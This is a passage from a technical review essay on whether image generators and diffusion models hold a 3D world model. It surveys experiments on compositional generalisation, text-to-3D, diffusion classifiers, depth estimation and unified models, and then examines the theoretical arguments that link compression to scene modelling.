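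The researchers saved copies of the network during training and tried three ways of getting each copy to generate a small blue circle: using the ordinary code, exaggerating the colour in the code, and adding the component for "blue" to the network's internal representation of the code. Over five training runs, the ordinary code worked from about 8,000 training steps in some runs and never worked reliably in others. The other two methods worked in every run from about 6,000 steps, but not much earlier.

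The network could therefore combine "small" with "blue" before the ordinary code made it do so. Park and colleagues also took the part that processes the code from a fully trained network and put it into copies from earlier in training. These copies could draw small blue circles from about the same point in training as with the other two methods. Later training thus seems mainly to have connected the code to an ability the network already had.

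A similar pattern appeared in photographs of faces. A generator trained without images of women in hats still failed to produce them from ordinary requests after two million training steps, but changing its internal representation did produce them. In a second test, which combined gender with smiling, ordinary requests for the left-out combination eventually worked.

Captions can create the same problem. If captions rarely mention that strawberries are red, a network may not learn to separate the colour from the fruit. Park and colleagues simulated this by leaving the word "red" out of some descriptions of red triangles. As they left it out more often, requests for blue triangles produced purple triangles and finally red ones.

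These experiments are strong evidence that diffusion models can generate combinations missing from their training, since the researchers made the data and know what was left out. But the code already separated the properties, so the models didn't have to discover them. Combining a colour with a size also requires no geometry. In the two-square world, the corresponding test leaves out of training the scenes where one square completely hides the other, and a generator needs a rule for occlusion to pass it.

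### The same object from behind

Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *DreamFusion*, used Imagen, a text-to-image generator, to make 3D objects without any 3D training data. The object is a neural radiance field, a small network that gives the density and colour at every point in space. A renderer can turn it into a picture from any camera position. The program starts with a random object and repeats these steps 15,000 times:

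1. It picks a random camera position and light, and renders the object.
2. It adds noise to the rendering, and Imagen predicts the noise from the noisy picture and the prompt.
3. It adjusts the object so that the rendering moves towards what Imagen's prediction implies.

This method is called score distillation. The adjustment follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\left[w(t)\,(\hat\varepsilon - \varepsilon)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

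Here $\theta$ is the numbers that define the object, $x$ is the rendering, $\varepsilon$ is the added noise and $\hat\varepsilon$ is Imagen's prediction of that noise. The weight $w(t)$ depends on the noise level. The last factor converts a desired change in the picture into a change in the object, while Imagen stays fixed.

Imagen evaluates one rendering at a time, and the views agree with each other because they all come from the same 3D object, so their consistency isn't evidence about Imagen. The object's shape is better evidence. Poole and colleagues removed the colours, shaded the bare surface and had CLIP pick the matching caption from a set. CLIP picked correctly 58.5% of the time, compared with about 1% for their version of an earlier method guided by CLIP instead of a generator. Imagen therefore seems to have learned something about how shading depends on shape, although other improvements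 in the method also contributed to the higher score.

The best-known failure is the Janus problem, named after the two-faced Roman god. In one test, a bulldog in a pirate hat had several faces and almost flat geometry. Each side still looked like a bulldog, and this version of the method scored highest when the researchers judged only unlit colour pictures.

We can't infer much about Imagen's knowledge of dogs from this failure alone, because the prompt didn't specify the camera's position. Most photographs of bulldogs show the face, so a face was a reasonable guess for every rendering. Poole and colleagues therefore added "front view", "side view", "back view" or "overhead view" to the prompt to match the camera's position, which improved the geometry.

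Failures that remain after this change are stronger evidence against a full 3D model. *Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm* (2023) reports that a generator asked for the back view of a peacock drew the front. *Text-to-3D Shape Generation* (2024), a survey, found that repeated faces persisted across various prompts despite several remedies, and describes the direct solution as further training that makes the generator aware of 3D. A generator with a usable model of the whole animal should be very unlikely to draw a face when asked for a back view. These failures fit the earlier finding that Stable Diffusion's activations often confuse the left and right legs of a chair when the viewpoint changes.

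A less damaging explanation is that captions may rarely mention the viewpoint, so the words "back view" may fail to draw on what the network has learned, much as the ordinary code failed to produce small blue circles. *Structural Energy Guidance for View-Consistent Text-to-3D Generation* (2026) identifies the shortage of some viewpoints in training pictures as a key cause of the repeated faces, and reduces them by steering the generator without further training. This makes it plausible that the generator has learned more about the backs of things than prompts reveal, but it isn't evidence that the generator derives every view from a single stored object.

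### Can an image model build a room to walk through?

Erkoç, Dai and Nießner (2026), in *WorldAgents*, asked whether image models contain a model of the 3D world and answered yes. They built a system that starts from a text description and turns up to 14 generated pictures into a scene that a user can view from new angles. Several other programs help the image model:

| Task | What performs it |
|---|---|
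| Moving the camera | a fixed rotation with a small random change |
| Deciding what the next part of the room contains | a vision-language model, which writes a prompt |
| Showing the known part of the room from the new position | AnySplat, a separate 3D reconstruction program |
| Filling in the missing part | the image model |
| Rejecting inconsistent views | a vision-language model, which also checks the updated reconstruction |

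AnySplat renders the known part of the scene from the new camera position and leaves the unknown areas black. The image model only has to continue the table, floor and walls into the black areas, because AnySplat has already worked out how the known part of the table looks from the new angle. The lines and lighting still have to match, but a model could learn much of that skill from flat pictures.

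The researchers measured the effect of each part using the generator FLUX.2 [pro] and the language model GPT-4.1:

| Parts in use | Match with the prompt | Image quality |
|---|---|---|
| Image model alone | 19.07 | 0.60 |
| With the checker | 20.24 | 0.62 |
| With the checker and the planner | 21.80 | 0.69 |
| With gap-filling in re-rendered views as well | 26.79 | 0.89 |

The last step accounts for about two thirds of the improvement in prompt matching. In the first setting, the image model received the earlier pictures and a verbal instruction such as "left", so it had to work out the new view itself. Of the four settings, this one comes closest to testing novel inference, and its scenes were blurry because the views didn't fit together well.

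Both scores come from CLIP-based measures of how well renderings match the description and how good they look, so neither measures whether the geometry is right. Most of the room also has no correct geometry to compare against, since the system invents it as it goes along. We would learn more about the image model from the share of views that the checker rejects.

The results from Erkoç and colleagues support the claim that image models can extend a view well enough for a 3D program, AnySplat, to use the output. This is more limited than their conclusion that image models have a grasp of 3D worlds. Because AnySplat stores the room, we can't infer that the image model does.

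### Situations that photographs rarely show

Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, tested 14 generators on scenes that break the laws of nature or society. Each of 1,092 scenarios has three prompts. The first describes an ordinary scene, the second changes a law and states the visible result, and the third gives only the changed law. If gravity pulled left, for instance, the second prompt might say that a dropped apple flies left, while the generator would have to infer this from the third.

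Vision-language models scored the pictures from 0 to 1. The table gives the scores from Qwen3-VL for some of the generators.

| Generator | Ordinary scene | Changed law, result stated | Changed law only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Bagel | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
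| Bagel with written reasoning | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

Most of the drop remains when the prompt states the result, so these generators often fail to draw an impossible scene even when they don't have to infer it. The scoring exaggerates the drop somewhat, because a generator that fails the ordinary scene automatically gets zero for both altered ones. Written reasoning helped Bagel, which again suggests that a language model can supply some of the inference.

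Two smaller experiments help explain the failures. Ten open generators scored between 0.80 and 0.90 on 113 pairs of things that rarely appear together, and between 0.92 and 0.99 on common pairs, so unusual combinations are only a modest problem. The same generators did badly on simple drawings of physical and other rules, scoring from 0.19 to 0.61 even when the rules were the real ones. Changing the rules often made little further difference, and Qwen-Image scored 0.40 both times. Lei and colleagues attribute much of the failure to habits learned from common scenes, but judging by these scores, the generators also seem to be bad at applying rules in general.

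It is debatable whether a model of our world should help a generator depict events that break physical laws. A generator that represents gravity correctly might draw an apple falling down even when asked for one falling up. *T2VPhysBench* (2025), a test of video generators, also requests impossible events, but it counts a drop in physical accuracy as a sign that the generator was misled. On these requests, Kling's score for one group of physical principles fell from 0.38 to zero. Requests to break physical laws therefore test how flexibly a generator can change its rules, and a failure is only weak evidence that it has no stored scene.

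Clocks make a better test because the right answer is exact and breaks no physical law. Advertisements usually show clocks at ten past ten, and so do generators. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 models for pictures of three clocks without specifying a time. All three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures.

Cazzaniga then asked 20 current models to draw clocks at 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. At 2:35, the minute hand should be 210 degrees clockwise from the top and the hour hand 77.5 degrees. All three clocks were correct in 34% of pictures when the prompt gave the times in digits, 30% when it described the position of each hand in words, and 75% when a drawing of the correct dials was added. Microsoft's MAI Image 2.5 went from none of nine pictures correct to all nine with the drawing. Such models can draw the hands in other positions but don't derive those positions from the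 time. However, the drawing also made some dials plainer, which may have made them easier to draw.

Two versions of GPT 2.5 got every picture right, with digits or words alone, on both platforms that Cazzaniga tested. So learning from photographs doesn't make the habit unavoidable. But the platforms may process prompts in hidden ways, so we don't know whether the image network or a language model worked out the angles.

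### How could we know that training never showed a case?

Photographs of clocks at 2:35 surely exist online, so the clock test measures how well a generator can depart from a common pattern. It can't establish that the generator worked out something its training never showed. Many supposedly unusual scenes have the same problem. The test prompts in *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) include a man welding without a mask and a chandelier hanging low to the ground, and people have probably photographed both.

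Outsiders can't search the training data of closed products. Even with open data, a search of captions would miss most cases, since someone who photographs a clock rarely writes down the time. Searching the pictures finds similar ones, but then we have to decide how similar they can be before the test scene no longer counts as new. Published test scenes can also end up in the training data of later models.

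Researchers could instead remove every example of a case and train a new generator. The filtering would have to be very thorough, because in the experiments with coloured shapes, the ability to change colour appeared after about ten pictures of large blue circles, though changing shape required more examples.

Another approach is to pick scenes at random from so many possibilities that training can't have covered them all. Three clocks can show 720 × 720 × 720 sets of times, or about 373 million. A randomly chosen set is probably missing from the training pictures, but a generator could still draw each clock from memory. A new scene is therefore a useful test only if the generator can't assemble the correct picture from familiar parts.

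Viewpoint tests can avoid this problem more easily. If a researcher arranges a room after the generator's release and photographs it from several positions, no training picture can show it. The generator receives some of the photographs and has to draw the view from another position. The researcher should score only the objects visible in the input photographs, because nobody could infer what is inside a closed cupboard. The correct view then depends on how these particular objects are arranged, which the generator can't work out from general knowledge of rooms.

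### How far beyond training do generators get?

Small diffusion models meet the criterion for new combinations of simple properties. Larger generators probably meet it for many everyday combinations, since they score well on rare pairs, but nobody has shown that those pairs were missing from training.

Present evidence doesn't show that an image generator meets the criterion by itself for new viewpoints, which matter most for a model of a scene. DreamFusion and WorldAgents both get their consistency from a separate 3D representation, and prompts for a back view can still produce a front view. This doesn't prove that generators lack the ability, especially the newest ones, because small models have turned out to have hidden abilities. But a generator that can't use the information it has about the back of an object when prompted for that view lacks much of what makes a world model useful.

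## Does a model that can draw a scene also understand one?

If a generator represents a street as a scene, with a car in front of a bakery, the same information should help it interpret a photograph of such a street. If it draws the car in front of the bakery but can't identify which is nearer in the finished picture, we have some reason to doubt that it has a single representation of the street. This failure isn't conclusive, because a model may be able to turn a scene into a picture without being able to do the reverse. In the row with two squares, for example, the drawing generator turns two positions and a depth order into a picture, but has no part that recovers those values from a picture.

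It could still recover them by trial and error. If it drew all 200 scenes and compared each one with the picture, only one would match, or two if the squares don't overlap. Researchers use a similar method to classify pictures with diffusion models.

### The generative AI paradox

West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that a model's ability to produce something can exceed its ability to understand it. People usually need to understand a subject before they can produce expert work on it. If $g$ and $u$ are scores for generating and understanding in a task $t$, the hypothesis is

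$$g(\text{human}, t) = g(\text{model}, t) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{human}, t) - u(\text{model}, t) > \epsilon$$

In other words, a person whose output is as good as the model's should understand it noticeably better than the model does.

To test this on pictures, the researchers gave Midjourney, a commercial generator that makes four pictures per prompt, 100 prompts from each of four collections. They counted a prompt as a success if the best picture matched it. People and CLIP-type models then chose which of two pictures fitted a prompt, a task where guessing would score 50%. In the hard version, Midjourney had made both pictures for the same prompt, but one contained a subtle mistake. The table gives percentages, with the largest OpenCLIP model in the last column.

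| Source of the prompts | Midjourney draws correctly | People choose correctly | OpenCLIP chooses correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (captions of real photographs) | 85.0 | 85.7 | 63.5 |
| PaintSkill (objects, counts and positions) | 80.4 | 98.6 | 70.8 |
| T2ICompBench (combinations) | 71.2 | 94.0 | 69.0 |
| DrawBench (rare words and difficult requests) | 62.6 | 100.0 | 69.1 |

When the wrong picture came from an unrelated prompt, people and OpenCLIP almost never made a mistake. West and colleagues also asked 1,871 questions about Midjourney's pictures. People got 96% to 98% right, depending on the collection. The best version of BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, got 85% to 91% right, and Google's chatbot Bard got only 56% to 74%.

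In the image experiments, Midjourney did the drawing and other models answered the questions, so the results don't show a gap within one model. CLIP's mistakes aren't evidence about what Midjourney represents. In the text experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did both jobs. The researchers also assumed, without asking people to draw, that an average person couldn't match Midjourney's style. That is probably true, but it has as much to do with manual skill as with understanding.

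### Classifying pictures by denoising them

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, tested the generator itself, without further training. Their method adds noise to a picture and has the network predict that noise several times, each time with a different caption. The caption that gives the smallest error wins:

$$\hat y = \arg\min_{y_i}\; E_i, \qquad E_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big\lVert \varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_\theta(z_{t_j},\, t_j,\, \tau(y_i))\big\rVert^2$$

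The symbols are those of the training loss, and $j$ counts the $N$ trials, each with its own noise and noise level. The method works because the training loss approximates how improbable the picture is, given the caption. If all captions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives

$$p(y_i \mid z) \approx \frac{e^{-E_i}}{\sum_k e^{-E_k}}$$

If two captions have errors of 1.0 and 1.7, the first gets a probability of 67%. Only the difference between the errors matters, which helps because the errors vary widely from one noise draw to the next. For a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog, the gap between the errors for "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" was much steadier than either error. The method therefore uses the same noise for every caption. It is slow, taking about 1,000 seconds to sort one picture into one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

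Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored 87.3% at identifying breeds of cats and dogs and 61.4% on ImageNet. An early CLIP model scored 85.4% and 58.2%, and a larger OpenCLIP model scored 94.6% and 76.8%. The generator can recognise many things it was trained only to draw, though not as well as a good specialised model.

Naming a breed requires little knowledge of a scene's layout. Winoground is a harder test, in which a model must match two captions to the right pictures. The captions use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". Stable Diffusion succeeded on 38.5% of the pairs, compared with 33.0% for OpenCLIP and 89.5% for people. Guessing would succeed on 25%. Stable Diffusion 2.0 uses the text encoder from this OpenCLIP model, so Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better connection between words and pictures.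 But when the captions differed only in words for relations or properties, Stable Diffusion scored 29.2%, barely above chance.

### When a better artist is a worse judge

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, applied the method to three versions of Stable Diffusion on ten existing benchmarks. The newest, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, was much better than the earlier two at drawing spatial relations but worse at classification. For prompts such as a parking meter to the left of a teddy bear, all three human judges accepted 113 of its 400 pictures, compared with 19 for version 2.0 and 6 for version 1.5. Its classification accuracy was 39%, against 43% for the earlier versions.

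Jeong and colleagues then had each generator classify pictures it had drawn itself, using only those the judges had accepted. The generators did well on their own pictures but much worse on those of the other versions, with an especially large drop for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Good results on a model's own pictures are weak evidence of understanding, since even a lookup table could match its own pictures to the right prompts. The generator made each picture to fit its prompt, so the denoising error with that prompt should be low.

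The researchers recovered much of the lost accuracy on real photographs by changing how much each noise level counts towards the total error. They chose these weights using 5% of the target data and left the network unchanged. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium therefore already contained at least part of the information, but the standard way of reading it out worked badly for photographs unlike the model's own glossy pictures.

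### Training a generator to draw depth maps

Denoising errors can rank a few captions, but there are far too many possible depth maps to score them all. Marigold, a depth estimator built from Stable Diffusion, generates the map instead. It treats a depth map as a greyscale image and compresses it with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. During fine-tuning, the denoising network receives a compressed image and a noisy version of its compressed depth map, and learns to remove the noise. The training images are computer-rendered scenes whose exact depth is known.

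Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*, describe several successors. One reduces the many denoising steps to a single step, which makes the estimate faster and removes the randomness. Another, Diception, handles several tasks and uses the prompt to select one. Their own system, GenCeption, starts from a video generator. The network receives the clean video instead of noise, with the noise level set to zero, and is trained to produce the depth map or other result in one pass.

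### Vision Banana

In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro. They continued training it on its original data, mixed with a very small proportion of perception tasks, and called the result Vision Banana. Its output for every task is a colour picture. For segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to each kind of object, a user might prompt it to colour skateboards pure yellow. A program then assigns each pixel to the category whose specified colour is nearest.

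Depth requires a more elaborate code because distances have no upper limit and colours do. With the researchers' settings, a distance of $d$ metres becomes

$$f(d) = 1 - \frac{1}{(1 + d/10)^2}$$

This gives 0.17 for one metre, 0.31 for two, 0.75 for ten and 0.77 for eleven, so a one-metre difference takes up more of the scale at short distances than at long ones. Each number is a position on a path from black to white along the edges of the cube of all colours. To decode the picture, a program finds the point on this path closest to each pixel's colour and converts that point's position back to metres.

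The main score, $\delta_1$, is again the share of pixels whose estimated distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. For a wall four metres away, any estimate between 3.2 and 5 metres counts as correct. The table compares Vision Banana with Depth Anything 3, a specialised depth estimator, on the four datasets where both have results.

| Photographs | Vision Banana | Depth Anything 3 |
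|---|---|---|
| NYU (rooms) | 0.948 | 0.963 |
| ETH3D (indoors and outdoors) | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| DIODE-Indoor | 0.917 | 0.838 |
| KITTI (driving) | 0.915 | 0.953 |
| Average | 0.929 | 0.918 |

Vision Banana's lead depends on DIODE-Indoor, without which Depth Anything 3 would be ahead by 0.944 to 0.933. On nuScenes, another driving dataset, Vision Banana scored only 0.643, compared with 0.840 for the specialised estimator UniK3D. But Vision Banana has to estimate absolute distance from the image alone, whereas Depth Anything 3 also receives the camera's optical settings, such as the focal length. Overall, Vision Banana is about as good as the specialists, which is impressive for a model that also generates images.

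Its segmentation results are similar. On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, it scored 69.9 on a measure of overlap between predicted and true regions, against 65.2 for SAM 3, a leading segmentation model, and 84.2 for a specialist trained on that dataset. On two other segmentation benchmarks, a Gemini language model helped by deciding whether the object was present or by rewording the question, so those results don't reflect the image model's ability alone.

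Vision Banana also kept its ability to draw. Human raters preferred its pictures to Nano Banana Pro's in 53.5% of comparisons for text prompts and 47.8% for edits.

### Did the generator already know about depth?

Gabeur and colleagues conclude that Nano Banana Pro already had the representations for visual understanding, and that tuning only made them usable. In support of this, the perception data were a small part of the training mixture and included no training data from the test datasets. Other researchers had also found that untuned generators can draw pictures resembling depth maps, although not in a format precise enough to score.

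But the tuning data supplied more than a colour code. They included rendered 3D scenes with exact depth, and a network can learn about depth itself from these. For segmentation, in-house models labelled pictures from the web, so some of those models' knowledge may have passed to Vision Banana. The paper gives the proportion of perception data only as "very low", which can still mean many examples in a huge training mixture.

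What the base model had already learned is even harder to attribute to image generation. Google hasn't disclosed Nano Banana Pro's training data, which may have included depth maps or segmented pictures. Because the model builds on Gemini 3 Pro, some of what it learned about scenes may also come from training to answer questions about pictures.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared video models of similar size that had learned in different ways but were tuned on the same data. Their video generator estimated depth better than V-JEPA and VideoMAE V2, two networks that learn by predicting hidden parts of videos. A version tuned only on synthetic videos of people also worked on animals and robots, so the tuning can't have taught it everything about those shapes. These results are better evidence than Vision Banana's scores for knowledge the model had before tuning, but they don't show that it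 came from learning to generate. Video generators learn from huge captioned datasets, and the amount of data may matter more than the task.

Most likely, Nano Banana Pro already had much of what it needed to estimate depth, and tuning added an output format and some accuracy. This doesn't establish whether the model uses the same information when it draws an ordinary street.

### Unified models

A unified model, which both answers questions about pictures and generates them, allows a more direct comparison. If it used one representation of scenes for both tasks, we might expect its skill at interpreting pictures to improve its drawings. In the 900-edit test, however, Pu and colleagues found that the four open unified models scored between 36% and 47% overall, while the four models built only for editing scored between 48% and 58%. Combining the two abilities didn't give these unified models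 an advantage in physical realism, but the gap doesn't show that it did any harm, because the models also differ in size and training data.

When the instruction described the result, Bagel, one of the unified models, gained even more than the dedicated editor FLUX.1 Kontext, rising from 45% to 66% and finishing slightly ahead of it. With the short instructions, having Bagel reason in writing before drawing raised its score by only about one point. Pu and colleagues take the results to mean that strong understanding isn't enough unless it is effectively connected to generation. But they didn't ask Bagel to predict the consequences in words, so we don't know how often it had the right answer and failed to draw it.

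Researchers can compare a model's understanding with its drawing by testing both on the same question. For example, they could ask a model which way a lamp's shadow will fall, then ask it to draw the shadow. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, built GapEval, a benchmark in which a model can answer each question in text or with a picture. They found a persistent gap between understanding and generation in nine unified models with various designs, and concluded that the models are unified only on the surface.

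*UniG2U-Bench* (2026) examines the opposite influence, whether the ability to generate pictures helps a model understand them, across more than 30 models. Unified models built on the same base model behaved much alike, far more so than those that shared only a similar architecture. This suggests that a unified model's understanding depends heavily on its base model, and less on how its makers attached the image generator.

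### Separate knowledge or a poor connection?

A gap in scores has at least three possible explanations. The model may store separate knowledge for answering and for drawing. It may have shared knowledge that it can't use for one of the tasks. Or one task may be harder, since a shadow's direction takes one word to state but many correctly placed pixels to draw. Most people can recognise a friend's face but can't draw it, and we don't conclude that they have two memories of it.

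Average scores can't distinguish these explanations, but results for individual questions can help. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in words and 50 in pictures. If success in one form were unrelated to success in the other, the model would get about 40 right in both. If every correct drawing relied on knowledge the model could also put into words, the overlap would be 50. Even a large overlap wouldn't prove the knowledge is shared, because some questions are easy in both forms. A researcher could check by teaching the model a new fact in words only, such as the shape of an invented animal, and then asking for a picture.

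For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a poor connection between the model's knowledge and its judgements explains at least part of the gap, since reweighting the noise levels improved those judgements without changing what the network had learned. Small diffusion models have shown a similar problem in drawing, with abilities that ordinary prompts failed to bring out. The evidence is less clear for unified models. Bagel improved with fuller instructions, so its ability to draw wasn't the only obstacle, but it may have either lacked the knowledge or failed to pass it to the image generator. The distinction matters because better prompts or light tuning could fix a poor connection, whereas a model with separate knowledge for describing and drawing could learn to describe a street correctly and still draw it wrong.

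## Does modelling photographs well require modelling the three-dimensional world?

A photograph records light that reached a camera from objects in a three-dimensional place. Moving the sun changes every shadow in the street, and moving the camera changes nearly every pixel. One could therefore argue that any generator must represent the places photographs show in order to model the photographs well. If this argument were sound, good pictures alone would be evidence of a world model, even in systems whose internals outsiders can't examine.

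### How many bits does a scene save?

A model that assigns a picture $x$ probability $p(x)$ can compress it to about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, so a better model of photographs gives shorter descriptions of them. Photographs come from scenes, so the shortest accurate description might list the objects, the light and the camera, then add any details these don't determine. If so, training that rewards short descriptions would reward modelling scenes.

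A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. At 3 bits per value, a plausible figure for a well-compressed photograph, it takes about 2.4 million bits. Describing a scene of 20 objects, with 10 parameters per object and 10 bits per parameter, takes 2,000 bits, less than a thousandth as many.

A supporter of the argument could call this a very cheap description, and a sceptic could reply that over 99.9% of the picture is something else. Neither point settles anything. The 2,000 bits don't specify the grain of the wood or the leaves on the trees, so most of the 2.4 million bits are needed either way. What matters is the saving:

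$$\text{saving} = B_{\text{surface}} - (B_{\text{scene}} + B_{\text{rest}})$$

Here $B_{\text{surface}}$ is the length of the best description that uses only surface statistics, $B_{\text{scene}}$ is the 2,000 bits that describe the scene, and $B_{\text{rest}}$ is the number of bits still needed for the pixels once the scene is known. Including the scene shortens the total description if it saves more than 2,000 / 786,432, or about 0.0025 bits per value, on the pixels. A saving of 0.01 bits per value comes to 7,864 bits, which is a net reduction of nearly 5,900 after subtracting the 2,000. At 0.001 bits per value, the scene saves only 786 bits, so including it makes the description longer.

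The saving should be largest where distant parts of a picture depend on each other. If forty railings cast shadows, one direction for the sun replaces forty shadow directions. The rules for turning scenes into pictures also take up bits, but the network stores them only once. Spread over a billion training photographs, even ten billion bits of rules add only ten bits to each.

However, a net gain of 5,900 bits is only a quarter of one per cent of the total. Many larger improvements are available in colour and texture, and training may stop before the model learns this one.

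### What the theorems assume

People sometimes support the argument with a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control systems. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published it in 1970 under the title *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Their regulator chooses an action $r$ when the system is in state $s$, and the two together determine an outcome. A good regulator keeps the outcomes as predictable as possible, which Conant and Ashby measure by their entropy. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state:

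$$r = h(s)$$

If a regulator chose at random between actions with different outcomes, it could make the outcomes more predictable by always choosing the same action. If the actions had the same outcome, choosing at random would be needlessly complicated.

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because $h$ matches each state of the system with an action. In this sense, a thermostat that turns the heating on below 18 degrees and off above it is a model of the room, even if it doesn't represent the walls or the radiator. If we treat a denoising network as a regulator meant to cancel noise, the theorem implies that the simplest of the best networks always gives the same prediction for the same input. Ordinary networks already do that, whether or not they represent a scene.

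Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, prove a result that comes closer to supporting the argument. They assume that $d$ hidden yes-or-no variables, $z$, generate the data through a reversible function, and ask when a network trained on tasks about the data will recover $z$. Many codes contain the same information, and Locatello's theorem shows that pictures alone can't identify the right one. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a preference for simple functions. They write each yes or no as +1 or −1, so that any function of these variables is a sum of products, and measure complexity by degree, the largest number of variables in one product.

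Suppose $z_1$ records whether a car faces left or right and $z_2$ records whether the sun is on the left or right. Another code could store $u_1 = z_1$ and $u_2 = z_1 z_2$, where $u_2$ records whether the car faces the sun. We can read the sun's side directly from $z_2$, which has degree 1, but recovering it from $u$ requires the product $u_1 u_2$, which has degree 2. However, $u$ is the simpler code for determining whether the car faces the sun.

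Zhang and colleagues prove that if all possible tasks are equally common, these advantages cancel out and no code is simpler on average. If tasks that are simple in terms of $z$ are even slightly more common, then with enough tasks the simplest solution recovers $z$ itself, apart from the order and signs of its entries. Computing a shared code first never makes the solution to a single task simpler, but it does make the solution to several tasks simpler if it reduces their total degree by more than $d^2$, where $d$ is the number of variables (400 for 20 variables).

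The result applies only loosely to image generators. Zhang and colleagues point out that reconstructing the input is often a poor task for learning a representation, because a model can succeed by copying the input. Denoising is close to copying when the picture is nearly clean, but not when it is very noisy. The many noise levels and captions could also serve as many tasks. Captions may help particularly, since some state a scene variable directly.

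A network's building blocks matter too. Zhang and colleagues show that a preference for simple functions can produce a scrambled code if what is simple for the network differs from what is simple in the tasks. For photographs, the most doubtful assumption is that the function from scene to data is reversible. You can't tell from a picture of two separate squares which is in front, and real photographs leave much more undetermined.

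### Different scenes can give the same photograph

Peter Belhumeur, David Kriegman and Alan Yuille described a particularly troublesome case in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity* (1999). Their result covers matte surfaces that a distant camera sees without perspective. Let $f(x,y)$ be the height of the surface towards the camera. We can replace it with

$$\bar f(x,y) = \lambda f(x,y) + \mu x + \nu y$$

where $\lambda$ flattens or deepens the surface and $\mu$ and $\nu$ tilt it. If we also adjust the paint and the light in the right way, the picture stays the same, including its shading and shadows. Sculptors of shallow reliefs take advantage of a similar effect.

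The brightness of a matte surface is $b \cdot s$, where $b$ points straight out from the surface, with a length equal to the share of light the paint reflects, and $s$ gives the light's direction and strength. Suppose a slope, seen in cross-section, rises at 45 degrees, with $b = 0.4 \times (-1, 1)$ and $s = (-1, 2)$. Its brightness is 0.4 × (1 + 2) = 1.2. If the relief is halved, with $b = 0.4 \times (-1, 2)$ and $s = (-1, 1)$, the brightness is still 0.4 × (1 + 2) = 1.2. The flatter surface has lighter paint, reflecting 89% of the light instead of 57%, and a weaker lamp that shines from a lower angle.

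A generator could therefore store every face at half its true depth, with the paint and light adjusted to match, and model pictures of this kind equally well. The ambiguity is smaller for ordinary photographs, which have perspective, shiny surfaces and objects of familiar size. A large collection also contains regularities that make some scenes more likely than others. For example, a wall usually has the same paint all over, but a flattened version of a curved wall would need paint that varies with the slope. Photographs can therefore favour one geometry without proving that it is correct. At most, the argument shows that a generator needs some scene description consistent with its pictures, and that description may differ from the scene we would measure.

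### What does it mean to model photographs well?

The argument also treats "modelling photographs well" as one achievement. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015), Lucas Theis, Aäron van den Oord and Matthias Bethge showed that a model can assign high probability to real pictures and still generate bad ones, and the reverse. Suppose a perfect model $p$ supplies one picture in a hundred and the other 99 are noise, with distribution $n$:

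$$q(x) = 0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,n(x)$$

The probability of any photograph falls by at most a factor of 100, so storing it takes at most $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ extra bits. That is a trivial addition to 2.4 million bits, even though 99% of the generated pictures are worthless.

A program that stores its training photographs and returns one at random produces perfect pictures, but it gives probability zero to almost every new photograph. Attractive pictures are therefore weak evidence that a generator models photographs well in general. A good compression score also doesn't guarantee correct shadows, because geometry may account for so few bits that a model could get it wrong and still score well.

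### New pictures without a scene

On a finite set of training pictures, a denoiser that achieves the lowest possible training loss reproduces those pictures. A generator that makes new pictures must therefore miss this optimum, which raises the question of how it does so while still producing sensible pictures.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, answer this for small convolutional networks. Such a network sees only a limited neighbourhood around each pixel and applies the same filters everywhere. Kamb and Ganguli derive the best possible denoiser under these two restrictions. In the notation of the noise equation, its estimate of clean pixel $i$ is

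$$\hat x_i = \sum_p w_p\, p_0, \qquad w_p = \frac{e^{-\lVert x_{t,i} - a_t p\rVert^2 / 2b_t^2}}{\sum_{p'} e^{-\lVert x_{t,i} - a_t p'\rVert^2 / 2b_t^2}}$$

Here $x_{t,i}$ is the noisy patch around the pixel, $p$ runs over all patches of that size in the training pictures, and $p_0$ is a patch's central pixel. Each pixel moves towards an average of training pixels, weighted towards those with similar surroundings. If two patches have squared distances of 2 and 4 from the noisy patch, their weights at $b_t^2 = 1$ are 0.73 and 0.27. At $b_t^2 = 0.1$, the closer patch gets more than 99.99% of the weight. As the noise falls, each pixel approaches the central pixel of one training patch, and distant pixels can match patches from different pictures.

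Kamb and Ganguli illustrate the resulting mosaic with a training set of one black picture and one white picture, and patches of three by three pixels. In the finished pictures, every pixel is black or white and matches the colour of most pixels in its patch. A huge number of pictures meet this condition, including one with a black left half and a white right half. Producing them requires no variable for an object, a distance or a light.

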